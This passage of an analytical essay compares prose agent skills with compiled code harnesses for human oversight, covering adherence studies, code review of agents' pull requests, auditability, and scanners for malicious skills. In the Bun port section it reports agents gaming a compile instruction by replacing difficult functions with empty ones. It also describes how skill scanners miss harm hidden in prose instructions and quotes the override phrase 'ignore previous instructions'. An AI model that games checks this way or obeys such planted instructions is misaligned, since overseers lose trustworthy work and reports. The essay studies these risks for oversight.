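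|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.3% | 25.2% | 2.5% |

The agent may or may not follow requirements left as written instructions. Even a requirement "built into the structure" can mean only that the program always asks a model to perform the step. The 2.5% of requirements that GPT-5.6-Sol lost are a greater concern for an overseer, because a harness can't enforce a rule it doesn't contain and will run without any visible error.

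Validation might not catch such a loss, because it compares the graph with the compiler's own reading of the skill, which a model produced. Suppose the compiler read the shop's 30 days as starting at purchase, when the shop meant delivery. The graph would be consistent and every step would have its inputs, but the harness would apply the wrong deadline every time. In the experiment, the experts' list could expose an error like this, but a company that compiles its own skills won't have such a list unless someone writes one.

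The team compiled each skill once with each model, so the results don't show how much a second compilation would differ. They checked for missing requirements but not for rules that a compiler had added without any basis in the skill. The skills come from fields with many strict requirements, so the results might be less dramatic for a skill that mostly offers advice.

### Better wording or enforcement

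Compiling a procedure into code makes vague text explicit and takes control of the order of the steps away from the model. If the explicit wording accounted for the improvement, a company could keep its procedures in prose and write them more clearly.

In tests with GPT-4o, Dantanarayana and colleagues used GEPA, an automatic method for improving instructions, to rewrite the skills specifically to raise adherence. After 45 trials, average adherence had risen from 32.6% to 37.2%.

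WorldBuilder013 and Li separated the two effects more cleanly. They compiled a skill into a state machine, then wrote the machine out as text, including its steps, conditions and stopping rules. In one setup, the model read this text and tried to follow it. In the other, a program ran the machine and called the model for individual steps. The table gives the share of tasks in which a run met every mechanically checkable requirement, such as delivering the file, using the right format or calling the right tool.

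| Type of task | Original skill | Compiled procedure, as text | Compiled procedure, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 96.5% | 75.4% | 100.0% |
| Mathematics | 45.5% | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Data analysis | 88.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| Questions about long documents | 33.3% | 19.6% | 96.1% |

Writing the procedure out explicitly raised full compliance only from about 66% to 68% on average across the four sets, and lowered it in two of them. Enforcing the same procedure raised full compliance to about 96%. Task success was also 16.8 percentage points higher with enforcement than with the text alone.

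No model judged these results, so they don't share the main weakness of the SIGIL experiment. But the checks cover only what each request required, not everything in the skill, and all the runs in this comparison used one model, qwen3.6-flash. A stronger model might follow the explicit text more closely. Even so, the experiment gives little support to the idea that agents depart from prose instructions mainly because they are unclear.

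An agent that fully complied with the procedure could also give a wrong answer. In the mathematics tasks, when a run ended in the state labelled "verified", this meant only that the file contained the answer the model had chosen. An overseer who took the label literally would wrongly assume that the answer had been shown to be correct.

### The case for leaving room for judgement

An overseer would want an agent to depart from its procedure in some cases, though every departure has counted as a failure so far. Suppose a manager mistypes the refund limit as $500 but leaves in the sentence requiring finance to approve sums over $50. A model that processes the whole text may detect the contradiction and request confirmation before paying. A function with a $500 limit pays every refund up to that amount. Because a model interprets a prose procedure on every run, each run is another chance to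 detect something odd and to stop or refuse. A program repeats its error for everyone it applies to, as Colorado's did.

When similar claims repeat, an agent that reads the procedure each time has several chances to become suspicious and stop, while the refund function has none. If the shop's agent had a 30% chance of becoming suspicious at each of the six claims for broken vases, and its judgments were independent, it would stop at least once in 88% of cases. In practice they would not be independent, because a model that accepts one $49 claim will probably accept the next for the same reasons.

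In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) first asked a model to turn prose skills into programs without seeing a trial run. In 32 of the 84 tasks in their analysis, a program failed visibly, and the model recovered by going back to the prose skill. In 10 others, a program returned a wrong answer without any error, and nine of those runs scored zero. A visible failure brings a model back into the process, but nobody is alerted when a program runs smoothly and returns a wrong answer.

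The full method, SkillCache, compiles a program from one completed run and replays it before anyone uses it. That made visible failures rare. In 481 later runs with compiled programs, the system handed a failed program back to the model only 11 times. But three programs had values from the original request written into them and gave wrong answers when the request changed. The replay couldn't catch this because it used the original request.

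The objection relies on a model using its freedom well when it reads prose, and the evidence for that is mixed. Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan at all, so their agents did not reliably recognize bad instructions. Han and colleagues gave six models 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but didn't call for its procedure. The models that were best at following skills tended to be worse at recognizing when not to use them. The sample is small and the result is weak, but it suggests that following a procedure well and knowing when it doesn't apply are separate abilities. Departures from a procedure can also be harmful, as when an agent leaves clinical notes on a disk.

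Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a harder case, in which a language agent controlling a mining submersible on the seabed, out of contact with people, finds an unknown form of intelligent life that the mining harms. They accept a real danger that the agent would keep mining, though they think a person might do the same. They argue that the agent would still write out its reasons, so people could at least understand its behaviour. A compiled mining procedure with no step for unexpected discoveries would also carry on, but it would leave no reasons for anyone to read.

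### Keeping judgement inside a harness

Defenders of compilation reply that a harness can keep the model's judgement where it is useful. *Compile Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a compiler that examines a skill one operation at a time and turns only suitable operations into programs, because compiling everything may sacrifice flexibility. SkillCache leaves a step in ordinary language if it requires judgement or a fresh look at the situation. SIGIL has SELECT for single decisions and DELEGATE for open-ended work. The health-data skill, for example, calls for a specialist review when summaries of patients' visits might affect clinical decisions. A harness can require that review and let the reviewer decide how to carry it out.

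The shop could use the same approach. Before each payment, its program would give a model the account's history and ask it to choose between "ordinary", "unusual" and "unsure". Only "ordinary" would lead to payment, and the other answers would go to a colleague. This would be better than the original prose in one respect, because the model would have to consider the account every time, whereas an agent following the prose might forget to.

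*Compile, Then Page* (2026) describes a system that compiles an operating procedure into a program, which a model then carries out. The model can depart from the program, and the system flags each departure without blocking it. The agent can therefore still respond to unusual cases, and an overseer gets a list of departures, which a prose procedure doesn't provide. But harmful departures also go ahead, so this approach suits actions that someone can undo.

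These designs preserve judgement about questions somebody thought to ask, but they are worse at catching things nobody asked about, partly because of how they save money. In SIGIL's harnesses, each model call receives only the information relevant to its step, which makes the average call four to six times smaller. WorldBuilder013 and Li's state machines similarly give each step only its declared inputs. A model that receives one photograph and the question "Is this vase damaged?" can't detect that the same account has sent five other photographs.

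What the agent does also depends on which answers the program accepts from a model. In WorldBuilder013 and Li's machine for mathematics problems, a model that checks the chosen answer can decline to give a verdict. At one point in the procedure, declining has the same effect as approval, and the run continues. At another, it triggers a second look. If a model wrote an objection where the program expected a label, the program could not read it and would send the run to its recovery routine. That routine can hand the task back to a model with the full skill, or simply try again. A refusal that would have stopped an agent working from prose might therefore look like a technical fault.

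Another model often decides which steps still require the agent's judgement. When Ni and colleagues compiled the same 87 tasks three times with each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced procedures made up entirely of programs in 68% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 51%. The models compiled from different runs, which may explain part of the difference. Still, how much discretion an agent keeps can depend on which model the developer used to compile its procedure, and a person overseeing the agent would have to inspect the compiled procedure to find out how much remains.

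### Which premises hold for which procedures

For a prose skill, it is true that the procedure is in ordinary language, and true in the weak sense that it drives the agent. The strong sense fails. The text makes some behaviour more likely, and an overseer can use it as a standard to judge runs against, but can't treat it as a description of what the agent will do. For code, the strong sense holds within limits that depend on the form:

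| Form of procedure | What it settles | What it leaves to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Prose skill | No step for certain | Every step |
| Skill with bundled scripts | What happens inside each script | Whether and when to run the scripts |
| Generated script | The steps of that script | What the next script will contain |
| Registered tool | What happens after a call | Whether to call it, and with what inputs |
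| Compiled harness | Which steps run, and in what order | Answers at model steps, and any requirements left as instructions |

Even a compiled harness doesn't determine what an agent does until something starts it. When Dantanarayana and colleagues tested their harnesses on SkillsBench, an ordinary agent chose which to use. Claude Opus 5 handed whole procedures to the harnesses, while GPT-4o and GLM-5.2 sometimes called the procedures piece by piece. Similarly, the shop's refund function can't pay more than $50, but it can't stop the agent from using a general payment tool instead if the agent has access to one.

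Once the procedure is in code, people may not be able to read it. In the harnesses that Claude Opus 5 compiled, about five sixths of the mandatory requirements are in the program's structure, where the agent can't skip them. But to learn what the agent will do, an overseer would have to read a program in Jac, a language few people know.

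## Readability: who can read the code, and how much of it

Readability is how well a given reader can tell from the text, in the time available, what a procedure will do. Anyone with a copy of a compiled harness can open the file, and the shop's manager can open the refund function, but they may not understand what they read.

Readability also differs from correctness. If the programmer had typed 500 instead of 50, the function would be just as readable, but it would pay refunds ten times too large. Readability gives somebody a chance to notice the mistake before the function pays anyone.

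### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm works, with examples such as spam filters and credit scoring:

- a company or government keeps the algorithm secret;
- people lack the technical skill to read it;
- the algorithm is opaque because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates.

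The refund function is opaque to the manager only because the manager can't program. It isn't secret, it contains no machine learning, and each line has one meaning, which a programmer can work out. A tool that runs on another company's server may be secret as well.

The manager can read all three sentences of the prose version, but a language model interprets them, and nobody can trace in detail how it will apply a word like "unusual". Moving the procedure into code removes much of this uncertainty, but the reader then needs to know how to program.

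There can also be too much ordinary code for even a skilled reader to get through. This stretches Burrell's last category a little, since a patient programmer could understand any one of a shop's 500 tools. But if nobody has time to read them all, the unread ones are in practice as opaque as code nobody is allowed to read.

### Who can correct the refund rule

Suppose the shop employs a manager, a finance officer, four people who answer customers and one programmer. The manager wrote the three sentences, and the other six can read them and object. Someone who answers customers might ask whether the 30 days start at purchase or at delivery. A reader would have to understand `(report.date - order.delivered).days > 30` to raise that question about the function. Only the programmer can do that, and the programmer wrote the function, so the number of people who can check the author's work has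 fallen from six to zero.

The rule is also harder to change in code. Suppose finance raises its threshold to $100. The manager could probably find `order.total > 50` and guess how to edit it. But the number 50 appears again in the refusal message on the next line, and if the manager changed only the first, the function would refuse a $120 claim for being "over $50". That mistake is harmless, but someone who can't program can't easily tell which mistakes are. The prose version also repeats the figure, but anyone who reads it can see a contradiction.

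Adding an exception takes more knowledge. To give regular customers 60 days, the manager would add one sentence to the prose. In the code, somebody would have to know how the shop's records mark regular customers and put the new condition before the line that refuses late claims.

The people who can no longer read the procedure are the ones who know the policy best. If the manager could read the code, she would notice that the rule about unusual accounts was missing. A programmer can read every line, but one hired last month might not know that the shop ever had the rule. The same division of knowledge caused problems in Colorado's benefits system.

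How many readers a procedure loses when it becomes code depends on the workplace. A team of programmers that turns its release checklist into a script loses few or no readers. The loss is greater for procedures covering refunds, welfare payments or clinical notes, because the experts in those areas are usually not programmers. A manager can regain some access by asking a language model to explain the code in plain words, but only a programmer could check that explanation.

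### What skilled readers find

Programmers have long read one another's changes before using them. This practice, called code review, gives the best evidence of what people notice when they can read the language. The most detailed study of what reviewers do is *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), by Bacchelli and Bird. They watched 17 Microsoft developers review code, classified 570 review comments from 200 discussions, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

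Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing code among 44% of both programmers and managers. Yet only 78 of the 570 review comments, or 14%, concerned defects. Of these, 65 were about small errors of logic, such as a wrong condition, while six raised high-level problems and five concerned security. The largest group, 29%, suggested improvements that did not affect whether the code worked, such as clearer wording or the removal of unused lines. The comments don't show what the reviewers missed, and good code would also attract few comments about defects. But several developers complained in interviews that reviewers looked for easy things, and one had seen people comment on formatting while missing security problems.

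A reviewer of this kind would have a fair chance of noticing if the refund function used `>=` where it needed `>`. The missing instruction to ask a colleague is a different sort of error, because every line in the function is correct and the fault is an omission.

Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of reviewing a change was understanding it, and above all the reason for it. One tester said the biggest need was to know "what instigated the change". Converting a procedure from natural language into code tends to drop this information. Reviewers at Microsoft could ask the author for it, and did so in person in 20% to 40% of cases. If an agent wrote a stored function during a run that ended months ago, the reviewer may have nobody to ask.

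Familiarity with the code helped reviewers a great deal. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly in that it was more detailed and more likely to reveal subtle defects. One respondent said that a small change in unfamiliar code can require reading far more than the change itself. Even with the eight-line refund function, a reviewer has to read definitions in other files to learn whether `order.total` includes postage or whether `pay` has its own limit.

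In an experiment from the same year, researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application that had seven known security flaws of three common types. None of them found all seven, even though they had the skill and access to read the code and were explicitly told to look for security problems. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

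In a later experiment on a single type of security flaw, many developers who had missed the flaw could identify it once the researchers warned them that it was there, although 60 participants still could not. This suggests that a warning might help reviewers, and a written procedure can serve as one. Someone who reviews the refund function with the three sentences beside it has a reason to look for the check on unusual accounts, and will find that it is missing.

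### How people review code written by agents

A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine and discuss before someone merges it into the project. Several studies from 2026 use public pull requests to find out how closely people check agents' work. Most of the data comes from 2025, so it describes how people dealt with agents that are now several generations old.

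Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Many projects review few changes of any kind, and a person can read a change without leaving a record, so it is more informative to compare agents' pull requests with people's in the same projects. The table gives this comparison, calculated from the team's counts for projects that had both.

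| Recorded review | 9,616 pull requests by agents | 5,574 pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Agents' work was slightly more likely to get some review. A person helped review about 30% of the pull requests in each group, but when people reviewed agents' work, an AI was usually commenting too.

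About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent, such as an instruction to fix an error, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's pull requests. Even the count of remaining comments overstates human scrutiny, because Duma and colleagues counted brief remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review.

The number of comments is a poor guide to how carefully people read. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers received more comments on average than people's pull requests, and takes this as a sign of more active reviewing. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found less discussion of agents' work than of people's. Different ways of counting automated comments may explain part of the disagreement.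 In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, AI wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests. The first two studies both report that projects merge agents' changes faster than people's.

Fast reviews could mean that reviewers skim, or that agents do simpler tasks. AI-written code may also make more work for reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when AI had written the code.

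It is not clear whether scrutiny is rising or falling, but Agarwal and colleagues found evidence that it rose for agents' changes. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' changes that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for people's changes, which was steady at about 14%.

But 40.1% of the agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for people's own pull requests. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's do if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. For oversight, it often seems more accurate to count the developer as the author, since someone who asked for a change and wants to finish the task is not well placed to question it. But the developer did not write the code and may be reading it for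 the first time.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half, and requests for changes became rarer. The average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last.

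Reviewers may have got used to approving agents' work and stopped looking closely, or the work may have got better. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because commenting fell most among reviewers whose approval rates rose most. The size of the changes stayed about the same, and approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. But none of this rules out improvement. Agents did get better during 2025, and a reviewer who finds less wrong will approve more and comment less.

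Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed up on the same data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looking at the wording of the comments. If reviewers were commenting without much thought, their comments might have become vaguer or more repetitive. Four measures, including how often comments referred to specific pieces of code and how often they suggested an action, showed no consistent decline. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were about as informative as before, which weakens the case that reviewers had stopped paying attention.

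The studies also provide little evidence about reading time. In the first of these two papers, the median delay between opening a pull request and a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that delay is probably time in a queue. None of the studies counted the defects that reviewers missed. Counting them would require a set of agents' changes with known faults, like the web application with seven flaws.

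All of this evidence concerns pull requests, where people at least have a chance to see the code. They may not have that chance with tools that an agent stores for its own use. In agent skill induction, for instance, the agent can start using a new function without anyone having seen it.

### How much one person can read

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* compares how many defects reviewers found at different reading speeds and with different amounts of code. It recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. It calls 200 lines a good limit for one review and 400 the absolute maximum, because reviewers find fewer of the defects when they have more code to read.

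Suppose the shop's agents have built up 500 tools of 200 lines each. Each tool is then the right size for one review. The total time is

500 tools × 200 lines ÷ 500 lines per hour = 200 hours

or five working weeks in which the programmer does nothing else. This is a minimum, because 500 lines an hour is the top of the recommended range. At half that speed, the job would take ten weeks. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to look up definitions in other files, write comments and check corrections.

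The work continues if the agents keep adding tools. Reading ten new ones a day would take four hours, about half of the programmer's working day. A shop that depends on one programmer would probably not accept that for long, and the reviews would become faster or stop.

The port of Bun shows how much more code AI agents can write than one person can read. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, supervised about 64 copies of Claude as they translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days and added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.

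At 500 lines an hour, reading the added code would take about 2,020 hours, or a year of full-time work. Someone who read day and night for all 11 days would have finished 13% of it. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take more than two and a half hours to read.

Sumner read a lot of the code, with the old and new versions side by side, but mostly supervised in other ways. Before the port began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which Sumner read over. Other copies of Claude reviewed every line against the original, and Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching discrepancies. The finished program also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks. When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner changed the instructions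 instead of correcting the code by hand, as when agents told to make the code compile were replacing difficult functions with empty ones.

Much of this supervision worked through ordinary language. A guide that one person could read governed a million lines of code, more than anyone could read in the time available. The guide described what the code was meant to do, and the tests and reviewers provided evidence that the code matched it.

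The port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. The team has fixed all of them, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Most of the regressions came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. One such line checked that something was true and, in doing so, added a file to a list. Zig ran this line in every version of the program, but Rust removes checks of that type from the version it builds for users. As a result, the file was never added, and a feature that updates web pages during development sometimes broke. Because the two lines are almost identical, a reader comparing them would have to know how Rust treats that kind of check to find the fault.

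The result is encouraging for people who want agents to write large amounts of code, but Bun had two advantages that the shop's tools lack. The team already understood the original program, and the port deliberately kept its structure, so anyone who could follow the old code could also follow the new code. Bun also had a large set of tests that people had relied on for years. An agent that writes a new tool from its own experience may start without a familiar original or established tests.

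### When code is easier to read than prose

People skim prose too, so it would be unfair to compare code that nobody has time to read with prose that everybody reads carefully. The median skill file in the registry that Gao and colleagues studied is about 1,250 words long. If the shop had 500 skills of that length, reading them all at 200 words a minute would take about 52 hours. That is a quarter of the time it would take to read the programs, and the shop could split the work among seven people, but few managers would set aside more than a week to read instructions.

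A reader can also finish a page of prose without knowing what it requires. The shop's prose leaves unclear when the 30 days start and whether a $60 order gets a partial refund of $50, no refund or a referral to someone else. Seven readers could each be confident of the meaning and disagree. Both answers are in the function, where a programmer can find them in under a minute.

Software teams have traditionally relied on code review to enforce their style guides, which can be long. Google's guide for one programming language is 31,000 words. Sumner prefers a language whose compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects certain mistakes automatically, so that reviewers don't need to remember the rules against them.

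Code can also be written with non-programmers in mind. The missing rule about unusual accounts might look like this:

```python
if account_looks_unusual(order.customer):
    return ask_colleague(order)
```

The shop's manager could probably follow these two lines, and would certainly notice if they disappeared. A short function with well-chosen names can be clearer than a page of instructions because it shows only the order of the steps.

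However, a function's name doesn't show how the function works. The manager can see that the procedure checks for unusual accounts, but what counts as unusual is defined inside another function. If that function only tests whether the account is less than 30 days old, the manager may think the shop has more protection than it does. Readers can tell that "unusual" is vague in prose and ask what it means, but in a function name the same word can seem to have a settled definition.

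### Separating the medium from the volume

Some of these difficulties come from the procedures being written in code. The shop would have them even with only one short function, and rewriting that function in prose would remove them. Others come from how much there is to read, since a shop with 500 prose files would have them too.

| Difficulty | One eight-line function | 500 prose files |
|---|---|---|
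| Staff who can't program can't check or change the rule | Yes | No |
| Near-identical text can behave differently for technical reasons | Yes | No |
| The meaning depends on definitions kept elsewhere | Yes | Sometimes |
| Readers disagree about what the text requires | Rarely | Yes |
| Nobody has time to read everything | No | Yes |
| Reviewers may pay less attention as they approve more | No | Probably |

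The last row is uncertain even for code, because the fall in comments that Yu and colleagues found may reflect better work by agents.

Agents now produce a lot of code, but they can write prose instructions just as quickly, so a large volume of material to review is not specific to code. The refund function, for example, is no longer than the prose it replaced. A shop that kept everything in prose to help its readers could even end up with more to read, because untested text skills can accumulate faster than tested programs, as they did in the experiments on agent skill induction.

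The two causes need different remedies. Hiring two more programmers would help the shop read its 500 tools, but the manager still couldn't correct the refund rule. Writing that rule with clear names and a sentence of explanation would help the manager, but it would do little to get the other 499 tools read.

With so many tools, the shop also has to decide what to read first. Most of the tools probably format reports or look up addresses, where a mistake does little harm. If 20 of the 500 can pay out money, the programmer could read those in eight hours, and the manager could sit in for the parts that deal with policy. To do this, the shop needs to be able to reliably identify those 20.

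## Auditability: what can be checked without reading every line

Auditability is how far people can check claims about a procedure and reconstruct its past runs. It is the best argument for code, because someone can establish certain facts about 500 programs without reading them. For example, the programmer can start looking for the 20 tools that pay out money by searching all 500 for the word `pay`, which takes about a second.

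### Checks on the refund function

A word search is quick, but it can miss a tool that calls `pay` through a second tool, or one that contacts the bank directly. A static analyser can follow many such chains of calls without running the code. The shop can also restrict the payment service to tools with a certain key, so the programmer knows which tools to read first.

Prose is harder to search than code. A skill with the instruction "make things right with the customer" may lead to a refund without containing any word about money. If one agent follows all 500 skills and has access to payments, any of them could lead to a refund.

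Declared types catch a different sort of mistake. Suppose the complaint form stores the answer to "Is it damaged?" as the text "no". Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the function would treat "no" as true and pay. If the programmer has declared that `damaged` must be a true-or-false value, a type checker can report the mismatch before anyone runs the function.

A test runs the function on a chosen case and compares the result with the expected one. In one test, damage is reported 30 days after delivery and the function should pay. In another, it is reported after 31 days and the function should refuse. The function passes both. The programmer can also state a general rule and have a testing program check whether the function follows it on thousands of random orders. This might find a case few people would think to test by hand, such as a report dated three days before delivery,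 which the function pays because −3 is not more than 30.

Tests cover only the cases somebody runs, but for a function this small, analysis can cover every case. The function can end in four ways, and only the last one pays. A run gets there only if the order total is at most 50, and the amount paid is that same total. An analyser collects the conditions along the path and asks whether any values could meet them while the payment exceeds $50. None can, which proves that

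*for every order and report, if the function calls* pay(*customer*, *amount*)*, then amount ≤ 50.*

The proof holds only if the total doesn't change between the check and the payment, and `pay` sends the amount passed to it. It also covers only a single call. The function keeps no record of past refunds, so a second call about the same vase pays again unless `pay` rejects it. The six claims at $49 come to $294, and each payment satisfies the rule.

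Version-control software lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file, for prose as well as code. With code, the programmer can also run both versions on last year's complaints and list those whose outcomes differ. If someone raises the limit from $50 to $100, the list should contain only newly paid claims for between $50 and $100, and anything else on it needs an explanation.

An investigator can check a disputed refund the same way, by rerunning the version of the function then in use on the original inputs. It will return the same decision. This requires the shop to have kept both the version and the inputs, which Colorado's benefits system did not. An agent following prose instructions may decide differently the second time, and its model may no longer be available.

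Finally, the programmer can check a tool without reading it by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with a fake payment service that records every attempted payment. This also works for prose skills, because an agent can follow them in the same environment.

### What a prose procedure offers

Apart from the sandbox, these methods are of little use on the shop's three sentences. This fits the low rating Badhe and colleagues give prose for checks before a run.

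The shop has to test an agent to find out how it will apply the prose. Suppose the shop submits 300 test claims for $51 and the agent refuses them all. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct refusals would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the shop can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. The function needs only one test at $51. The results of the 300 trials also apply to only one model in one harness, and the shop would have to repeat the trials after changing either.

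Such trials can test behaviour that the function doesn't have. For example, a tester can invent a five-year-old account that suddenly reports six broken vases, and see whether the agent asks a colleague.

### Checks need something to check against

A test can show that the function pays a claim from an account opened yesterday, but that is a failure only if somebody expected the function to do something else. Such expectations belong in a specification, a statement of what a program is supposed to do. Here the specification is the prose that the shop replaced with code, so neither the tests nor the proof can show that the function was meant to include the instruction to ask a colleague.

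Tests based on the function will confirm whatever it does. A programmer who works from the three sentences instead will be unable to write a test for the second, because none of the function's results means "ask a colleague". That would reveal the gap, but only to someone who still has the sentences.

A good specification helps only if something applies it. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) re-examined a published collection of correct and faulty programs that researchers had used to test LLM code reviewers. For one of the collection's three sources, the tests contained the right comparisons, but the released code never ran them. Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit with stronger tests.

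Some specifications apply almost everywhere. Few tools have a good reason to send passwords to a stranger's server, so a security scanner can look for that without any document from the shop. Most available measurements concern general checks like this one.

### Why analysers make mistakes

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits all such analysis. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

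The payment limit shows why. Suppose a checking program could always tell whether a program pays more than $50. Take any program P, switch off any payments it makes, and build a new program that runs P and then pays $51. The new program pays more than $50 exactly when P finishes. The checking program could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for all programs.

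An analyser that always gives a yes or no must therefore be wrong about some programs, though its designers can choose which kind of mistake it makes. Suppose another of the shop's tools reads its refund limit from a settings file. A strict analyser flags the tool because the file might contain 500, so it raises some false alarms. A lenient one passes the tool because nothing in the code looks wrong, so it misses some real faults.

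The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the refund function, and developers can write procedures in a restricted form that is easier to analyse. WorldBuilder013 and Li test whether a run can skip a required check. Their test always finishes because their state machines have a limited number of steps and the test assumes that a run may take any branch. It may report a way to skip the check that no real run would take, but it won't miss one that the machine allows. The theorem also isn't a reason to prefer prose, since an agent following prose instructions can write and run its own programs.

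### What scanners find in public skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 skills collected from two public marketplaces in December 2025. Simple patterns and small classifiers picked out suspicious skills, and a language model then judged each one. The scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of all the skills scanned.

About half of the flagged skills had only low-severity vulnerabilities, such as not specifying which version of a software package to install. High-severity patterns, such as disguised code or the collection of passwords, appeared in 5.2% of all skills. When the team read the 87 riskiest skills, they found clear signs of malicious intent in 23.

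The scanner found vulnerabilities in 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of skills with only prose. The paper describes skills with scripts as 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the rate was about 1.7 times as high. Scripts can do more damage than text, and they also give a scanner more to recognise. Of the skills that reached the final stage, 90% got there through the pattern rules alone, and many of those rules describe code. The difference may therefore be partly due to what the scanner could detect.

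On 200 skills labelled by experts, 86.7% of the scanner's warnings were right, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Ordinary users can get much worse results. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, a free scanner that builds on this research, looks for 64 patterns and has an optional second stage in which a language model considers context. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how Workloft, a small firm, ran SkillSpector without the second stage on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files.

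The scanner reported 276 high or critical findings. The firm reviewed them all and found nothing malicious. Seven accurately described risky settings or habits, and 269 were false alarms. Some skills triggered warnings because they quoted the phrase "ignore previous instructions" to tell the agent to disregard it. The firm's own security scripts triggered others because they contained the patterns they were meant to block.

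The firm then planted ten malicious skills, and the scanner blocked nine. The tenth used JavaScript to send private settings to a remote server. The scanner couldn't trace data flow in JavaScript, so it rated the problem only medium. Ten samples are too few for a reliable detection rate. The same blocking rule would have stopped 41 of the 107 harmless items, so Alfred and Bob treat a block as a reason for a person to review the item.

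One of NVIDIA's patterns, which covers high-impact decisions made without a person's involvement, comes close to describing the gap in the refund function. A match would show the programmer that the tool pays without asking anyone, but many tools do that because their owners want them to.

Different scanners also find different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from the public registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one. This is partly by design, since VirusTotal looks for known malware in files, while SkillSpector checks what a skill's instructions and permissions would allow.

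Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two experts judge 180 skills from the same registry without seeing the scanners' results. The experts flagged any skill that deserved a person's attention, whether or not it was malicious. Pattern rules caught about 22% of the skills the experts flagged, VirusTotal 25% and a model-based scanner 61%. Of the skills that every scanner had passed, the experts flagged 24%.

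### Harm in code and harm in prose

These surveys don't show whether harm is easier to find in code than in natural language, because nobody knows how much the scanners missed in either. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *MalSkillBench*. They assembled 3,944 malicious skills, most of which a model had written on request, and 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless. Some of the malicious skills contained harmful code, while others were harmful only in their written instructions.

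| Scanner | Caught when the harm was in code | Caught when it was in prose | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (model-based) | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with a model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

All four scanners caught more attacks when the harm was in code than when it was in prose, though the gap was small for the best scanner. It caught 97.6% of the attacks in prose, which contradicts the abstract's description of it as collapsing on them. The weaker scanners had the most trouble with instructions to slip biased or false content into an agent's answers, and AI-Infra-Guard caught only 35.8% of those. Ordinary skills also tell an agent what to write, so a scanner has to judge whether an instruction suits the skill's stated purpose.

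The comparison isn't perfectly even. Guo and colleagues ran each generated skill in a sandbox and kept those that worked. Harmful code left traces such as network connections, but for prose they mostly relied on a model's judgement and also kept skills whose instructions the test agent had recognised and refused. According to *SkillSecurer* (2026), the public release omits the evidence from these runs, so other researchers can't easily recheck the labels.

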